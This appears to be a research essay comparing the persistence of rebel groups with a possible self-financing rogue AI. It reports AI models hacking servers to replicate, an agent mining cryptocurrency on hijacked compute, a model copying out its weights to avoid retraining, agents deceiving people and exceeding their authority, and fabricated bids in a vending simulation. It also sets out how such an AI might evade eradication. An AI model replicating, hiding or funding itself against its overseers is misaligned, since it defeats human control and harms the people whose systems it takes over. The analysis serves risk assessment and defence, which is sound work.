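Another explanation is that wealth damages rebel groups from within. *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (Weinstein, 2005) describes a rebel "resource curse", similar to the one that weakens state institutions in resource-rich countries. Leaders with money can attract recruits by offering quick rewards, but this fills the group with opportunists who care little about its long-term goals, and leaders cannot easily tell them apart from committed recruits. A group that can offer only hardship and distant promises has less of this problem, because few opportunists want to join.

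This could explain why rich rebels do not win, since taking a capital requires fighters who will accept great danger for a reward that may never come. It explains less clearly why they last. People who joined for money also have a reason to desert when the pay stops or to sell information to the army. If income ruins discipline, it should make a group easier to destroy as well as less likely to win. Explaining why these rebels survive without winning therefore requires a further assumption, that guarding a mine or a smuggling route takes much less commitment than conquering a country.

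Money does not seem to damage every group. Blattman, in *Paul Staniland studies armed groups in Kashmir in a new paper*, quotes Staniland's conclusion that the effect depends on how closely a group's members are connected. Groups built on strong existing social ties can take in large resources quickly without losing discipline, while groups with weak ties suffer from infighting and become ineffective. If Staniland is right, money strengthens some rebel groups and damages others, and an average across groups hides the difference. The resource curse would then be a problem of weak organisation that money brings out.

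Fearon notes that an insurgency may "succeed" by giving rebels and government agents a better living than any peace deal they could rely on. This resembles the claim that leaders who profit from a war come to prefer it to victory. But in his model it happens because they cannot trust a deal, and the leaders would still rather have the whole region than a share of the smuggling. Observers who see a commander getting rich cannot easily tell whether he no longer wants to win or just doesn't expect to.

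A trustworthy guarantee from outside could persuade a commander who does not believe the government's promises to stop fighting, but one who prefers the war would also need peace to pay him more than the war does.

### When the enemy is not worth finishing off

Some rebels survive because the government does not try hard to defeat them. Fearon suggests this as one reason sons-of-the-soil wars last so long. These wars usually involve few fighters and pose little threat to the central government, so eliminating the rebels completely is not worth the effort. In his data, wars with about 500 deaths a year lasted 15.1 years on average, and wars with about 39,000 lasted 8.2. The difference disappears when Fearon controls for other features of the wars, almost entirely because sons-of-the-soil wars tend to be small and long.

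Suppose a rebel band would cause $10 million of damage a year forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present value of that damage is $100 million, so the government would lose by spending $300 million on a campaign that was certain to destroy the band. If the damage rose to $40 million a year, its present value would be $400 million and the campaign would be worth its cost.

Income can keep a rebel band alive at a level the government tolerates, but a band that uses its money to do more damage gives the government a reason to spend more on destroying it. Such a band is undefeated only in the sense that nobody has fully tried to defeat it. Governments may also misjudge when a small problem becomes a large one, and a group they neglect can use the time to grow.

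### Guerrilla warfare

How the two sides fight also affects how long a war lasts. In Fearon's terms, two wars can have the same balance of strength but very different chances of stalemate. If guerrillas have a 1% chance of winning each year and the government has a 4% chance, the war lasts 20 years on average. Coup plotters might also be four times as likely to lose as to win, but if their chance of winning is 20% and the government's is 80%, one side is certain to win within a single period.

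*Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2014) compares three kinds of fighting across 147 civil wars from 1944 to 2004. In a conventional war, both sides have heavy weapons and fight along clear front lines. In an irregular war, lightly armed rebels use guerrilla tactics against a regular army. In the third kind, both sides are poorly armed, as in the fighting between militias in Liberia.

| | Irregular wars | Conventional wars |
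|---|---|---|
| Average length of finished wars | 113 months | 40 months |
| Government won | 66% | 38% |
| Rebels won | 11% | about 40% |

With controls for income per head, terrain, population and other possible causes, irregular wars still lasted more than twice as long as conventional ones. A second dataset, covering 903 years of conflict, gave a similar result for duration. In that dataset, governments were still significantly less likely to win conventional wars than irregular ones, but the difference in rebel victories was no longer statistically significant.

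These results resemble the pattern in the second step, because guerrilla warfare seems to make rebels last longer without giving them a good chance of winning. Balcells and Kalyvas think people regard it as an ideal weapon for the weak because they mistake long wars for successful ones. But the results also count against the idea of an undefeated rebel, because guerrillas often last for many years and then lose. Governments won two thirds of the irregular wars that ended, counting wars that ended without any political concessions to the rebels as government victories.

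Rebels usually choose guerrilla tactics because they are too weak to fight in any other way. The type of war therefore partly reflects the power to target and is not a completely separate cause. Money can make rebels strong enough to fight differently. In Libya in 2011, foreign support and NATO air power allowed the rebels to match the government's forces in a conventional war, which they won. With a larger income, a group that would have fought a long guerrilla war might instead fight a short conventional one.

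Foreign support also gives rebels resources from outside the population they live among. Balcells and Kalyvas find that wars lasted about twice as long when rebels had substantial foreign support. In their main analysis, it had no significant effect on who won, but in an alternative version it made rebel victory significantly more likely. As with contraband, the evidence about victory is weaker than the evidence about duration.

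### Distance and valuable land

Armies lose strength as they move away from their bases. *Dude, Where's My Conflict?* (Buhaug 2010) traces this idea to the economist Kenneth Boulding, who called it the loss-of-strength gradient. *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (Buhaug, Gates and Lujala 2009) finds that wars last substantially longer when they are fought far from the government's main stronghold, along remote borders, or in regions with valuable minerals. It also finds that wars are more likely to end quickly when the rebels are better at fighting, which agrees with *It Takes Two*.

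Their theory uses a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. In a simple version, a side's chance equals its strength divided by the total strength of both sides. Suppose the rebels have a strength of 10, and the government has 100 in the capital but can bring only 10 to a distant valley. Because of the distance, the rebels have an even chance of surviving in the valley, but they have only a 9% chance of winning the war by taking the capital.

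The same example shows a problem with the second step. If the rebels use their income to double their strength to 20, their chance of holding the valley rises from 50% to 67%, and their chance of taking the capital rises from 9% to 17%. The first gain is larger in percentage points, but the second almost doubles the chance of conquest. Whether money helps survival more than conquest therefore depends on how the gain is measured, and money improves both chances on either measure.

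Geography also makes it harder to tell whether income prolongs a war. Lujala (2010) finds that oil and gas reserves in a conflict zone lengthen the war whether or not any oil or gas has been produced. Rebels cannot sell oil that is still in the ground, although they might extort money from companies that hope to drill for it. The result suggests that valuable land can prolong a war because both sides want to own it, even if it funds neither side.

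### Which reasons would apply to other opponents

Several of these explanations depend on features of rebellions that another kind of opponent might not share. The table groups the explanations by the part of the pattern they help explain.

| Reason | What it helps to explain | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker side can hide | Survival | Cover and a lack of good information |
| Income pays for continuing | No surrender | Income that exceeds costs |
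| Neither side can rely on a deal | No settlement | Changes in strength and nobody to enforce promises |
| Defeating the weaker side is too expensive | Survival | Damage that stays small |
| Attacking exposes the attacker | No victory | Attacks that need large or visible forces |
| Money attracts uncommitted recruits | No victory | Human recruits |
| Leaders prefer profit to victory | No victory | Greed |
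| Armies weaken with distance | Survival and no victory | Land |

The first four reasons don't require villages, mines or fighters, so they could apply to any weaker party that can hide and earn money, including a rogue AI. The problem of trust might be worse with an AI than in Fearon's model, where only the government's strength changes. Fearon notes that governments also worry that autonomy will strengthen regional radicals, who will then demand more. People negotiating with an AI that could grow stronger would have the same worry, and would have reason to attack it while they still had the advantage.

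The reasons rebels fail to win carry over less well to an AI. An AI that ran more copies of itself would not have to recruit opportunists or march an army to a distant capital, and it need not develop a taste for profit. The main reason that could still hold it back is that attacking exposes the attacker, but this would apply only if the AI could not do serious damage without revealing where it was. The explanations from civil war therefore give better grounds for expecting such an AI to survive than to remain weak.

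## What a rogue AI would need to pay its own way

In Fearon's model, rebels with no chance of winning keep fighting only if the war earns them at least as much as it costs. A rogue AI would also have to cover its costs, but it would pay for compute instead of food and rifles. The third step of the argument assumes it could do so with income like a smuggler's. The evidence for this assumption comes from chip prices, tests of separate abilities and a few incidents.

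### Earning, copying and adapting

In July 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed an early threat model, or account of how a harm could come about, that included an AI paying its own way. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) says the threat model concerned the capacity of AI agents to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. One step was to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.

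In November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR followed this with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR's work, lists the abilities that such an AI would have to combine:

- making money to pay for its operation;
- acquiring computing resources;
- installing copies of itself and keeping them running;
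- adapting to changing circumstances and security measures.

Failing at any one of these can make the others useless. Stolen money does not help an AI that cannot get a server, and a new copy on a rented server soon stops if nobody pays the rent.

Some versions of the threat model require less of the AI. Pan and colleagues quote one from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that concerns survival "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". An AI that met this standard might fund itself, but it would not have shown that it could persist, because nobody would have tried to stop it.

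Since METR set out these ideas, two leading AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes. Anthropic at first treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It reduced this to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication into a research category, where it no longer holds back a release. These decisions show how the companies rank replication against other threats, and they aren't evidence that AI systems have become worse at it. Test results suggest the systems have become better.

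### What it would cost to run

The cost of running an AI depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of copies. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, give rental prices for the Nvidia data-centre chips they used in 2026 (A100s and H100s). They used these chips to run models from the Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download.

| What the AI runs on | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
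|---|---|---|
| One A100, enough for a small Qwen model | $1–2 | about $9,000–18,000 |
| Two H100s, enough for a larger Qwen model | $5–8 | about $44,000–70,000 |
| 10,000 H100s | $25,000–40,000 | about $219–350 million |

The last row shows what a large population of copies might cost. Renting 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year. The prices that Air and colleagues give work out to $2.50 to $4 an hour for each H100, which would raise the total to between about $219 million and $350 million.

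The North Korean thefts mentioned earlier show that sums of this size can be stolen. But North Korea's hackers are trained, and their government will not arrest them, so their success doesn't show that a fugitive AI could steal as much.

However, a rogue AI can pay its own way at any scale if the average copy earns as much as it costs to run. For a small model on one A100, that is $1 to $2 an hour. If frozen accounts and middlemen took 40% of what a copy earned, it would have to bring in between $1.70 and $3.30 an hour, which is still very little.

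As the AI makes more copies of itself, they begin to compete for the same money. Ten thousand copies cannot all defraud the same victims or take the same freelance job. If the AI could earn at most $20 million a year from everything within its reach, that would pay for between 570 and 910 H100s, however many copies it made. A shortage of money would therefore limit the AI's growth long before it threatened the AI's survival.

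An AI could also cut its costs in a way that rebels cannot, by stopping all but one of its copies when money ran short and starting more when its income recovered. It might also switch to a smaller model that needs fewer chips, although a smaller model would probably earn less and might not pursue the same aims. Rebel fighters have to eat every day and go home if they aren't paid, so a loss of income can end a rebellion. An AI that lost income might only have to do less at once, so its survival may depend less on income than a rebel group's does.

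### Whether an AI could earn it

Ordinary online work seems the simplest source of income for a rogue AI, but competition could keep the earnings low. Anyone can rent the same chips, download the same model and offer the same service, so the price should fall towards the cost of the compute. A rogue AI would also have to pay to stay hidden. It would earn more if it ran a model that its competitors could not, such as one stolen from a leading company, or if it turned to crime.

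AI models have done poorly in the available tests of earning real money. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. Renting a single A100 to run a much smaller model for four days would have cost between $96 and $192, so Claude did not earn enough to cover even that. In another experiment, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and its scheduling mistakes forced the shop to close for three days.

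Four days is a short time to start a business, and four runs is a small sample. A commercial model may also avoid dishonest ways of making money that a rogue AI would use. A later test by Andon Labs suggests that this restraint can be weak. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes the test, a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machine businesses for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182. It also made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

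If that money had been real, it would have covered roughly a year's rent on one A100. But in the simulation, no customers called the police and no bank froze the account. The result is better evidence that a model will cheat for profit than that it could fund its own operation by doing so.

Current AI systems may be better suited to some parts of crime than to business. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that agents can complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, and gives finding software weaknesses as an example. Agents do much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent will do. An AI with this mix of abilities could probably break into a system and steal money, but would probably struggle to move the money unnoticed and keep it.

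One AI agent tried to make money without being told to. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME, an agent built by researchers at a lab associated with the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME took chips the researchers had set aside for its training and used them to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations in return for digital coins. The cloud service's firewall detected the activity.

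The researchers attributed this behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, rather than to a conscious decision. ROME was also not financing itself. It still ran on its developers' servers, and the mining increased their costs.

### Smuggling, extortion and the need for suppliers

Conrad and colleagues linked long wars more firmly to smuggling than to extortion, and thought mobility was the reason. A rogue AI might have several kinds of income, some more mobile than others.

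| Source of income | How easily it moves | Whose cooperation it needs | Closest rebel counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid online work | Easily | Customers and a payment company | Smuggling ordinary goods, such as cocoa |
| Fraud and theft | Easily | Someone who will accept or exchange the money | Piracy |
| Ransom for data or access | Easily, from one victim to the next | Victims who agree to pay | Extortion |
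| Mining on other people's chips | Only by taking over new machines | A buyer for the coins | Seizing a mine |

The distinction between smuggling and extortion does not apply neatly to a rogue AI. Ransom is a form of extortion, because the money comes from threats. But rebels who extort a mining company have to stay near the mine, whereas an AI could threaten a firm in one country today and another elsewhere tomorrow. If mobility is what helps smugglers last, ransom belongs with smuggling. Mining coins on hijacked chips, by contrast, depends on particular machines, and the income stops as soon as the owner notices and switches them off.

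Having several sources of income could help a rogue AI, as smuggling several goods seems to help rebels. An AI could work, steal and demand ransoms at the same time, and lose one source without losing the others. But sources that look separate may depend on the same exchange or payment company. Blocking the AI's accounts there could then stop several of them at once, which is less likely for a rebel group that sells timber to one dealer and gems to another.

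Rebels also need dealers to buy goods such as diamonds, and a dealer takes a share and may inform the authorities. An AI with cryptocurrency has less need of a dealer. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is almost the same as acquiring resources in general. For that reason, some tests of self-replication include setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

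A rogue AI would still have to spend its money on compute, and here the comparison with smuggling is weakest. Rebels can buy rice and ammunition from many small sellers. Large amounts of compute come from data centres, and Bollinger and colleagues noted that a few companies supply most of the computing power behind the most capable models. These suppliers can ask customers to identify themselves. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models could not reliably get past identity checks for cloud computing.

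A rogue AI could earn money without holding territory and, like a smuggler, could move its business from place to place. But every copy would have to run on a physical machine, and its largest expense would be computing, bought from suppliers who are easy to find and regulate. A human accomplice could rent the machines, but the AI would then depend on someone who could report it, much as insurgents depend on villagers.

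### From renting compute to taking it

An AI could avoid rent by running on other people's machines without permission. This still counts as self-financing, since stolen compute would keep it running just as stolen money would. The AI would also not need to find customers, exchange coins or pass identity checks. It would, however, need to be good enough at breaking into suitable machines and setting up copies of itself there.

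The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested many of the necessary skills separately. Its RepliBench tests, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing them on new machines and staying in operation. Air and colleagues report that, for 15 of the 20 kinds of task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

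That standard is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts will more likely than not succeed at least once in ten. Ten attempts may be realistic for a harmless task such as configuring a server, but they are less realistic for a theft, where one failure can alert the owner.

Air and colleagues also cite a report in which the institute found that measured ability at self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But an AI that often succeeds at separate tasks may still usually fail to complete them all. If it had to complete five steps with a 60% chance at each and no second attempts, it would finish all five about 8% of the time.

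Other experiments combined more of the steps. Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI systems had copied themselves with no human help. According to Air and colleagues, one Qwen model in that study succeeded in 70% of attempts, but it had direct access to the machine it was copying itself to. In their own tests, Air and colleagues withheld that access and told each model to break into a server, copy a full set of weights and software onto it and start a working replica.

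| Model that did the copying | Runs with a working replica |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on a single A100 | 33% |

These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so its success rate over all runs was about 15%. The percentages that exclude refusals are more useful for judging ability, since a rogue AI would presumably not refuse. The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead, because their own weights are on company servers they could not reach.

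In a further demonstration, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to a Qwen model on a rented machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than readers might draw from these numbers, because the researchers built every target themselves, gave each an easy weakness and left out the defences that real servers usually have. They also told the model which machine to attack. Only a small share of servers on the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They did not test whether a model could find such servers, or whether its copies could survive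 once someone noticed them.

These limits help reconcile the experiment with more cautious assessments. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that limited laboratory demonstrations were still far from robust persistence. They thought agents still lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Three months later, Air and colleagues showed that models could copy themselves onto unprotected machines, which is one part of persistence and perhaps not the hardest.

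*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated in August 2026 that current AI abilities were insufficient for a loss of control. It cites the International AI Safety Report for this judgement, so the two are not independent findings.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give the most sceptical reading of the evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies, checking whether each measured what it was supposed to measure and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed on it had conflicting results.

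In their scheme, this rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that replication is unlikely. Their review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, before the sharpest improvement that Air and colleagues measured, from 16% to 81% between two versions of Claude.

### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

An AI might also start with free compute from the company that built it. METR studied this possibility between 16 February and 16 March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored those models. METR looked for signs that agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

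METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small deployment of this kind, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent could obtain roughly as much compute as the employee it worked for could. But its activity would leave traces in cloud logs and billing records, and to last for weeks it would have to avoid any serious mistake.

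A rogue deployment inside a company would run on the company's computers without paying for them, so it would not need to fund itself. To become independent, the AI would have to take its weights elsewhere and find another way to run them. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights. An AI's ability to start a rogue deployment inside a company is therefore weak evidence that it could survive outside.

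METR also considered what might motivate an agent, and found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish or appear to have finished. In one example from 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular paid model, but the account had run out of credit, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

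A rebel group needs money for as long as it wants to fight, but an agent that takes extra compute to complete a task has no obvious reason to keep earning once the task is over. Self-financing would become useful to an agent only if it pursued an aim with no natural end.

METR acknowledges limits to its findings. Any company could have left the study without the public finding out, and companies could ask METR to remove confidential details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The findings describe models from early 2026, and METR expected that within months agents would become substantially better at keeping a rogue deployment going. It tentatively plans to repeat the study in late 2026.

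### Whether it has already happened

As of early October 2026, no self-financing rogue AI appears to have been confirmed outside a test. Agents did get onto the internet without permission that year, most prominently in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) cites sceptics who point out that the agents in such incidents were working towards goals people had set. The agents also ran on compute their developers paid for, so even the most serious incidents did not test whether an AI could support itself.

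The first self-financing AI may be released deliberately rather than escape. Air and colleagues think that criminals and state-backed groups both have reasons to release self-replicating agents, for example to spy or to avoid sanctions. Such an agent would not be rogue while it served its owner, but it could become rogue if the owner lost control of it or abandoned it, even if it had not wanted independence at the start. By then it might already have a source of income and copies on several machines.

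Tests have given mixed results on whether models try to replicate without being told to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the setting, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. But the UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. Models seem to try mainly when researchers give them a specific reason to.

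The lack of a confirmed case of a self-financing AI is moderately good evidence that no large one exists, since thousands of rented or stolen chips would leave bills and victims. It is weaker evidence against small ones, because a single copy on one A100 would need only a few tens of dollars a day, and neither its bank nor the chip's owner would have much reason to suspect that the customer was not a person.

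## Whether a dispersed rogue AI could be eradicated

One copy of an AI on a rented chip might go unnoticed for a long time if nobody was looking for it. The fourth step of the argument is the stronger claim that people could not eradicate the AI even if they looked hard. Whether that is true depends on how quickly they find its copies, how quickly it makes new ones, and what counts as success.

### Stopping, deleting and preventing a restart

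Eradicating a rogue AI would mean removing its stored copies as well as its running ones. Running copies are easier to find because they use electricity, occupy chips and send data over a network. A stored copy is just a file that could sit on an unplugged drive for years without using power or sending data, so no search could prove that none remained.

A stored copy cannot start itself. A person or another program has to load it onto suitable chips, and it then becomes as visible as any other running copy. Defenders who could not find every file might still prevent a restart by monitoring the places where the AI could run, but they would have to continue for as long as a copy might exist.

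Defenders could not hope to delete every copy if the AI used weights that anyone can download, such as those of the Qwen models, because thousands of people would have the same file for ordinary reasons. They would instead have to look for whatever made this AI different, such as extra training, stored instructions or a record of its accounts and passwords.

Gruetzemacher (2026) builds the emergency plan in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* around a similar distinction. Containment cuts the AI off from the infrastructure it needs, including data centres, networks and electricity. The AI may survive this stage as long as it can no longer operate freely. Threat neutralisation must then remove the danger before normal service is restored, or the emergency will resume. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant clones on many devices and start up again when the restrictions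 end.

### A model of the hunt

A simple model shows how the speed of the search affects the outcome. Suppose the AI's copies are in n hidden groups, each on its own machines. Each month, defenders find and destroy each group with a small probability p, and each group sets up a new one with a small probability r. Biologists use the same model, called a birth-death process, to study whether small populations die out.

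Let q be the chance that one group and all the groups descended from it eventually disappear. The next thing that happens to the group is either its discovery, with probability p/(p + r), or the founding of a new group, with probability r/(p + r). In the second case there are two groups, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². So:

q = p/(p + r) + q² × r/(p + r)

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = p/r. If r is no greater than p, the AI is certain to die out eventually. If r is greater than p, the chance that it dies out is p/r for one group and (p/r)^n for n groups.

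Suppose defenders find 5% of the groups each month (p = 0.05), while each group has a 6% chance of founding another (r = 0.06). The chance of eradication then depends heavily on how many groups exist when the hunt begins.

| Groups at the start | Chance that all of them die out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 50 | 0.01% |

Now suppose better security reduces r to 0.04. With 50 groups at the start, the chance of eventually eradicating them all goes from almost zero to certain, but the median time to do so is about 23 years. After ten years, an average of 15 groups would remain. If defenders also doubled the rate at which they found groups, to 10% a month, the median time would fall to about five years.

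The outcome therefore depends on a threshold, and defenders who have only just crossed it succeed slowly. They might not know whether they had crossed it. After a year, 50 groups would have grown to 56 on average if r was 0.06, or shrunk to 44 if it was 0.04. Chance alone could easily change either number by seven or more, and defenders would not have an exact count of hidden groups.

The formula also assumes that the number of groups can grow without limit, but an AI's income would limit how many it could support. With such a limit, a run of bad luck would eventually destroy every group even if r was greater than p, though this could take an extremely long time. If p is 0.05 and r is 0.06, an AI that starts at its limit would last about 28 years on average if the limit was 10 groups, 120 years if it was 20, and around 10,000 years if it was 50. Cutting off an AI's income could therefore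 make eradication realistic even if defenders never found groups faster than the AI could replace them.

### When one flaw exposes every group

The model assumes that finding one group does not help defenders find the others. That assumption is unlikely to hold for copies of the same AI, which might rent servers in the same way, use the same software or send money through the same exchange. Investigators could also study a captured copy to predict how the others would behave, because they would all have the same weights.

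Suppose investigators discovered such a flaw and used it in a sweep that had a 95% chance of destroying each of the 50 groups. They would have an 8% chance of destroying all 50 at once, but on average only two or three groups would survive. Even if the hunt then continued at the old rates (r = 0.06), the chance of eventual eradication would be about 66%, compared with 0.01% before the sweep.

An AI could reduce this risk by making its groups different from each other and forbidding contact between them. But groups that never communicated could not share money or warn each other, and groups that used different models might develop different aims. Shared flaws can also help the AI. If it discovered a weakness in software that many data centres used, it could set up dozens of new groups in a week. A threshold based on average months would then be a poor guide to whether the AI could be eradicated.

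### Why eradication might fail

METR's 2024 threat model argued that shutting down an AI's hidden clusters of chips would be impractical. In the model above, that would mean p stays low. The claim is most plausible for small clusters, because defenders would have to find a few suspicious chips among a very large number doing ordinary work, and the chips' owners might not know that anything was wrong.

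Borders could make the search harder. Gruetzemacher notes that acting against an AI that had spread across countries would require either international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. If one government refused to search its data centres, the groups there would be safe and could keep founding new groups elsewhere. Rebels similarly use neighbouring countries as safe bases.

A government that shelters a rogue AI controls the electricity and buildings the AI depends on, and might seize the AI for its own use. If it succeeded, the AI would no longer be rogue in the sense used here, though it could still be dangerous. The safest refuge might be a country where the authorities neither control the AI nor look for it. Such a country would also need enough suitable chips, which rules out many places where rebels hide.

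The closest historical evidence comes from malicious software, especially botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers of Emotet, one of the largest botnets. It had infected more than 1.6 million computers by the US Justice Department's count. In April, the police used those servers to remove the software from infected machines. Emotet was back by November, with help from another botnet, TrickBot. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected machines.

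The Conficker worm spread to millions of Windows computers starting in late 2008. Security companies and researchers took over the web addresses it used to receive instructions, and its makers abandoned it. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected.

Emotet returned because people who knew how to run it were still free and could rebuild it. A rogue AI would need no human operator, so any surviving copy might be able to rebuild the operation itself. Conficker survived in huge numbers after it had stopped being useful to anyone, which shows how hard it is to delete every copy of a program, but also that the remaining copies can be nearly harmless.

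Both are also well-known examples of botnets that survived, while others never came back. A capable AI model, unlike botnet software, is too large to run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer.

### Why eradication might succeed

The size of the weights gives defenders some advantage because large files take longer to copy. The Qwen model that copied itself using a single A100 has 27 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights), which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with a trillion parameters would take up about 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the smaller file would take a little over an hour to copy and the larger one almost two days, which gives monitoring systems more time to detect the transfer.

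An AI could break a large file into pieces to make the transfer less obvious. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents encrypted a stolen 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public site. Weights of 54 gigabytes are more than 3,000 times as large, so moving them unnoticed would be considerably harder, though an AI could do it slowly.

A large model is much harder to run than to store. A two-terabyte model fits on one ordinary hard drive, but running it at full precision would take at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Together these chips could draw about 17 kilowatts, more than ten average American homes use. Companies and universities own most such chips, and they have good reason to notice when somebody else is using them.

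Payments also leave traces. Bitcoin transactions are on a public ledger, so investigators who connected one payment to the AI could follow the money to other accounts. An AI that stole its compute would avoid this problem, but the theft might show up in the owner's electricity bill or in slower service for paying customers.

Groups with more chips and income would be more dangerous but also easier to find, because they would leave more of these signs. Defenders would therefore tend to destroy the most powerful groups first, leaving small ones that ran weaker models or existed only as files. This makes suppression to a low level a much more realistic goal than eradication, unless the small groups could do serious damage without growing.

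Time could help either side. If chips become cheaper and more common, a stored copy will be easier to restart in ten years than it is now. But by then it will be an old model, and defenders will probably have much more capable ones. An AI that could improve itself while in hiding might avoid falling behind, but the compute it would need would make it easier to find.

### Drastic options

If the search failed, governments could try to stop a rogue AI everywhere at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, examines three ways to do this when an AI has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe:

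- setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area;
- shutting down the global internet;
- sending specialised "tool AI" to fight the rogue AI.

He chose options that one actor could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study concluded that none of the three was a reliable solution, because they all involve great uncertainty, catastrophic side effects and severe practical obstacles. A summary by 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, adds that the internet has so many cables and backup routes that shutting it down might be impossible, and that the rogue AI might exploit an AI sent against it.

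An internet shutdown might also have to last for years. Suppose it worked perfectly, so that no group could start another. If defenders still found only 5% of the groups each month, the model of the hunt suggests they would need about seven years to have an even chance of finding all 50. The world would have to do without the internet for all that time, and defenders would have to search without it. A shutdown of a few weeks would interrupt the AI's activities but would probably not eradicate it.

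An electromagnetic pulse could destroy many running copies, but an unplugged or shielded drive might survive. Tool AI could be more useful, because it might raise p without destroying the infrastructure that people depend on. It is also the option closest to ordinary cybersecurity, and defenders could use it against one group at a time.

Being spread across many machines protects a rogue AI only if the people trying to stop it do not know where it is or cannot get the machines' owners to act. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in many data centres, and suggests that killing a rogue AI could require shutting down large parts of the internet. But Claude's developer could stop the copies of Claude without doing so, because it knows where they are and the data centres would cooperate.

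Gruetzemacher proposes matching the response to the severity of the incident. Against a hostile AI, the lowest of his three levels involves closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and deploying countermeasure AI. The middle level includes shutting down networks and denying the AI compute. The highest includes shutting off electricity and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He warns that losing power could directly affect life-support equipment.

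No government would have good reason to use the most destructive measures against an AI that merely stole money and survived, so its weakness would partly protect it, as it does some small rebel groups. Those measures would make sense only if the AI seemed about to become a far greater threat, and by then it might have spread further. Gruetzemacher argues that countries should make food, medicine and power supplies more robust in advance, so that leaders could order a shutdown with less harm.

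### The Hugging Face incident

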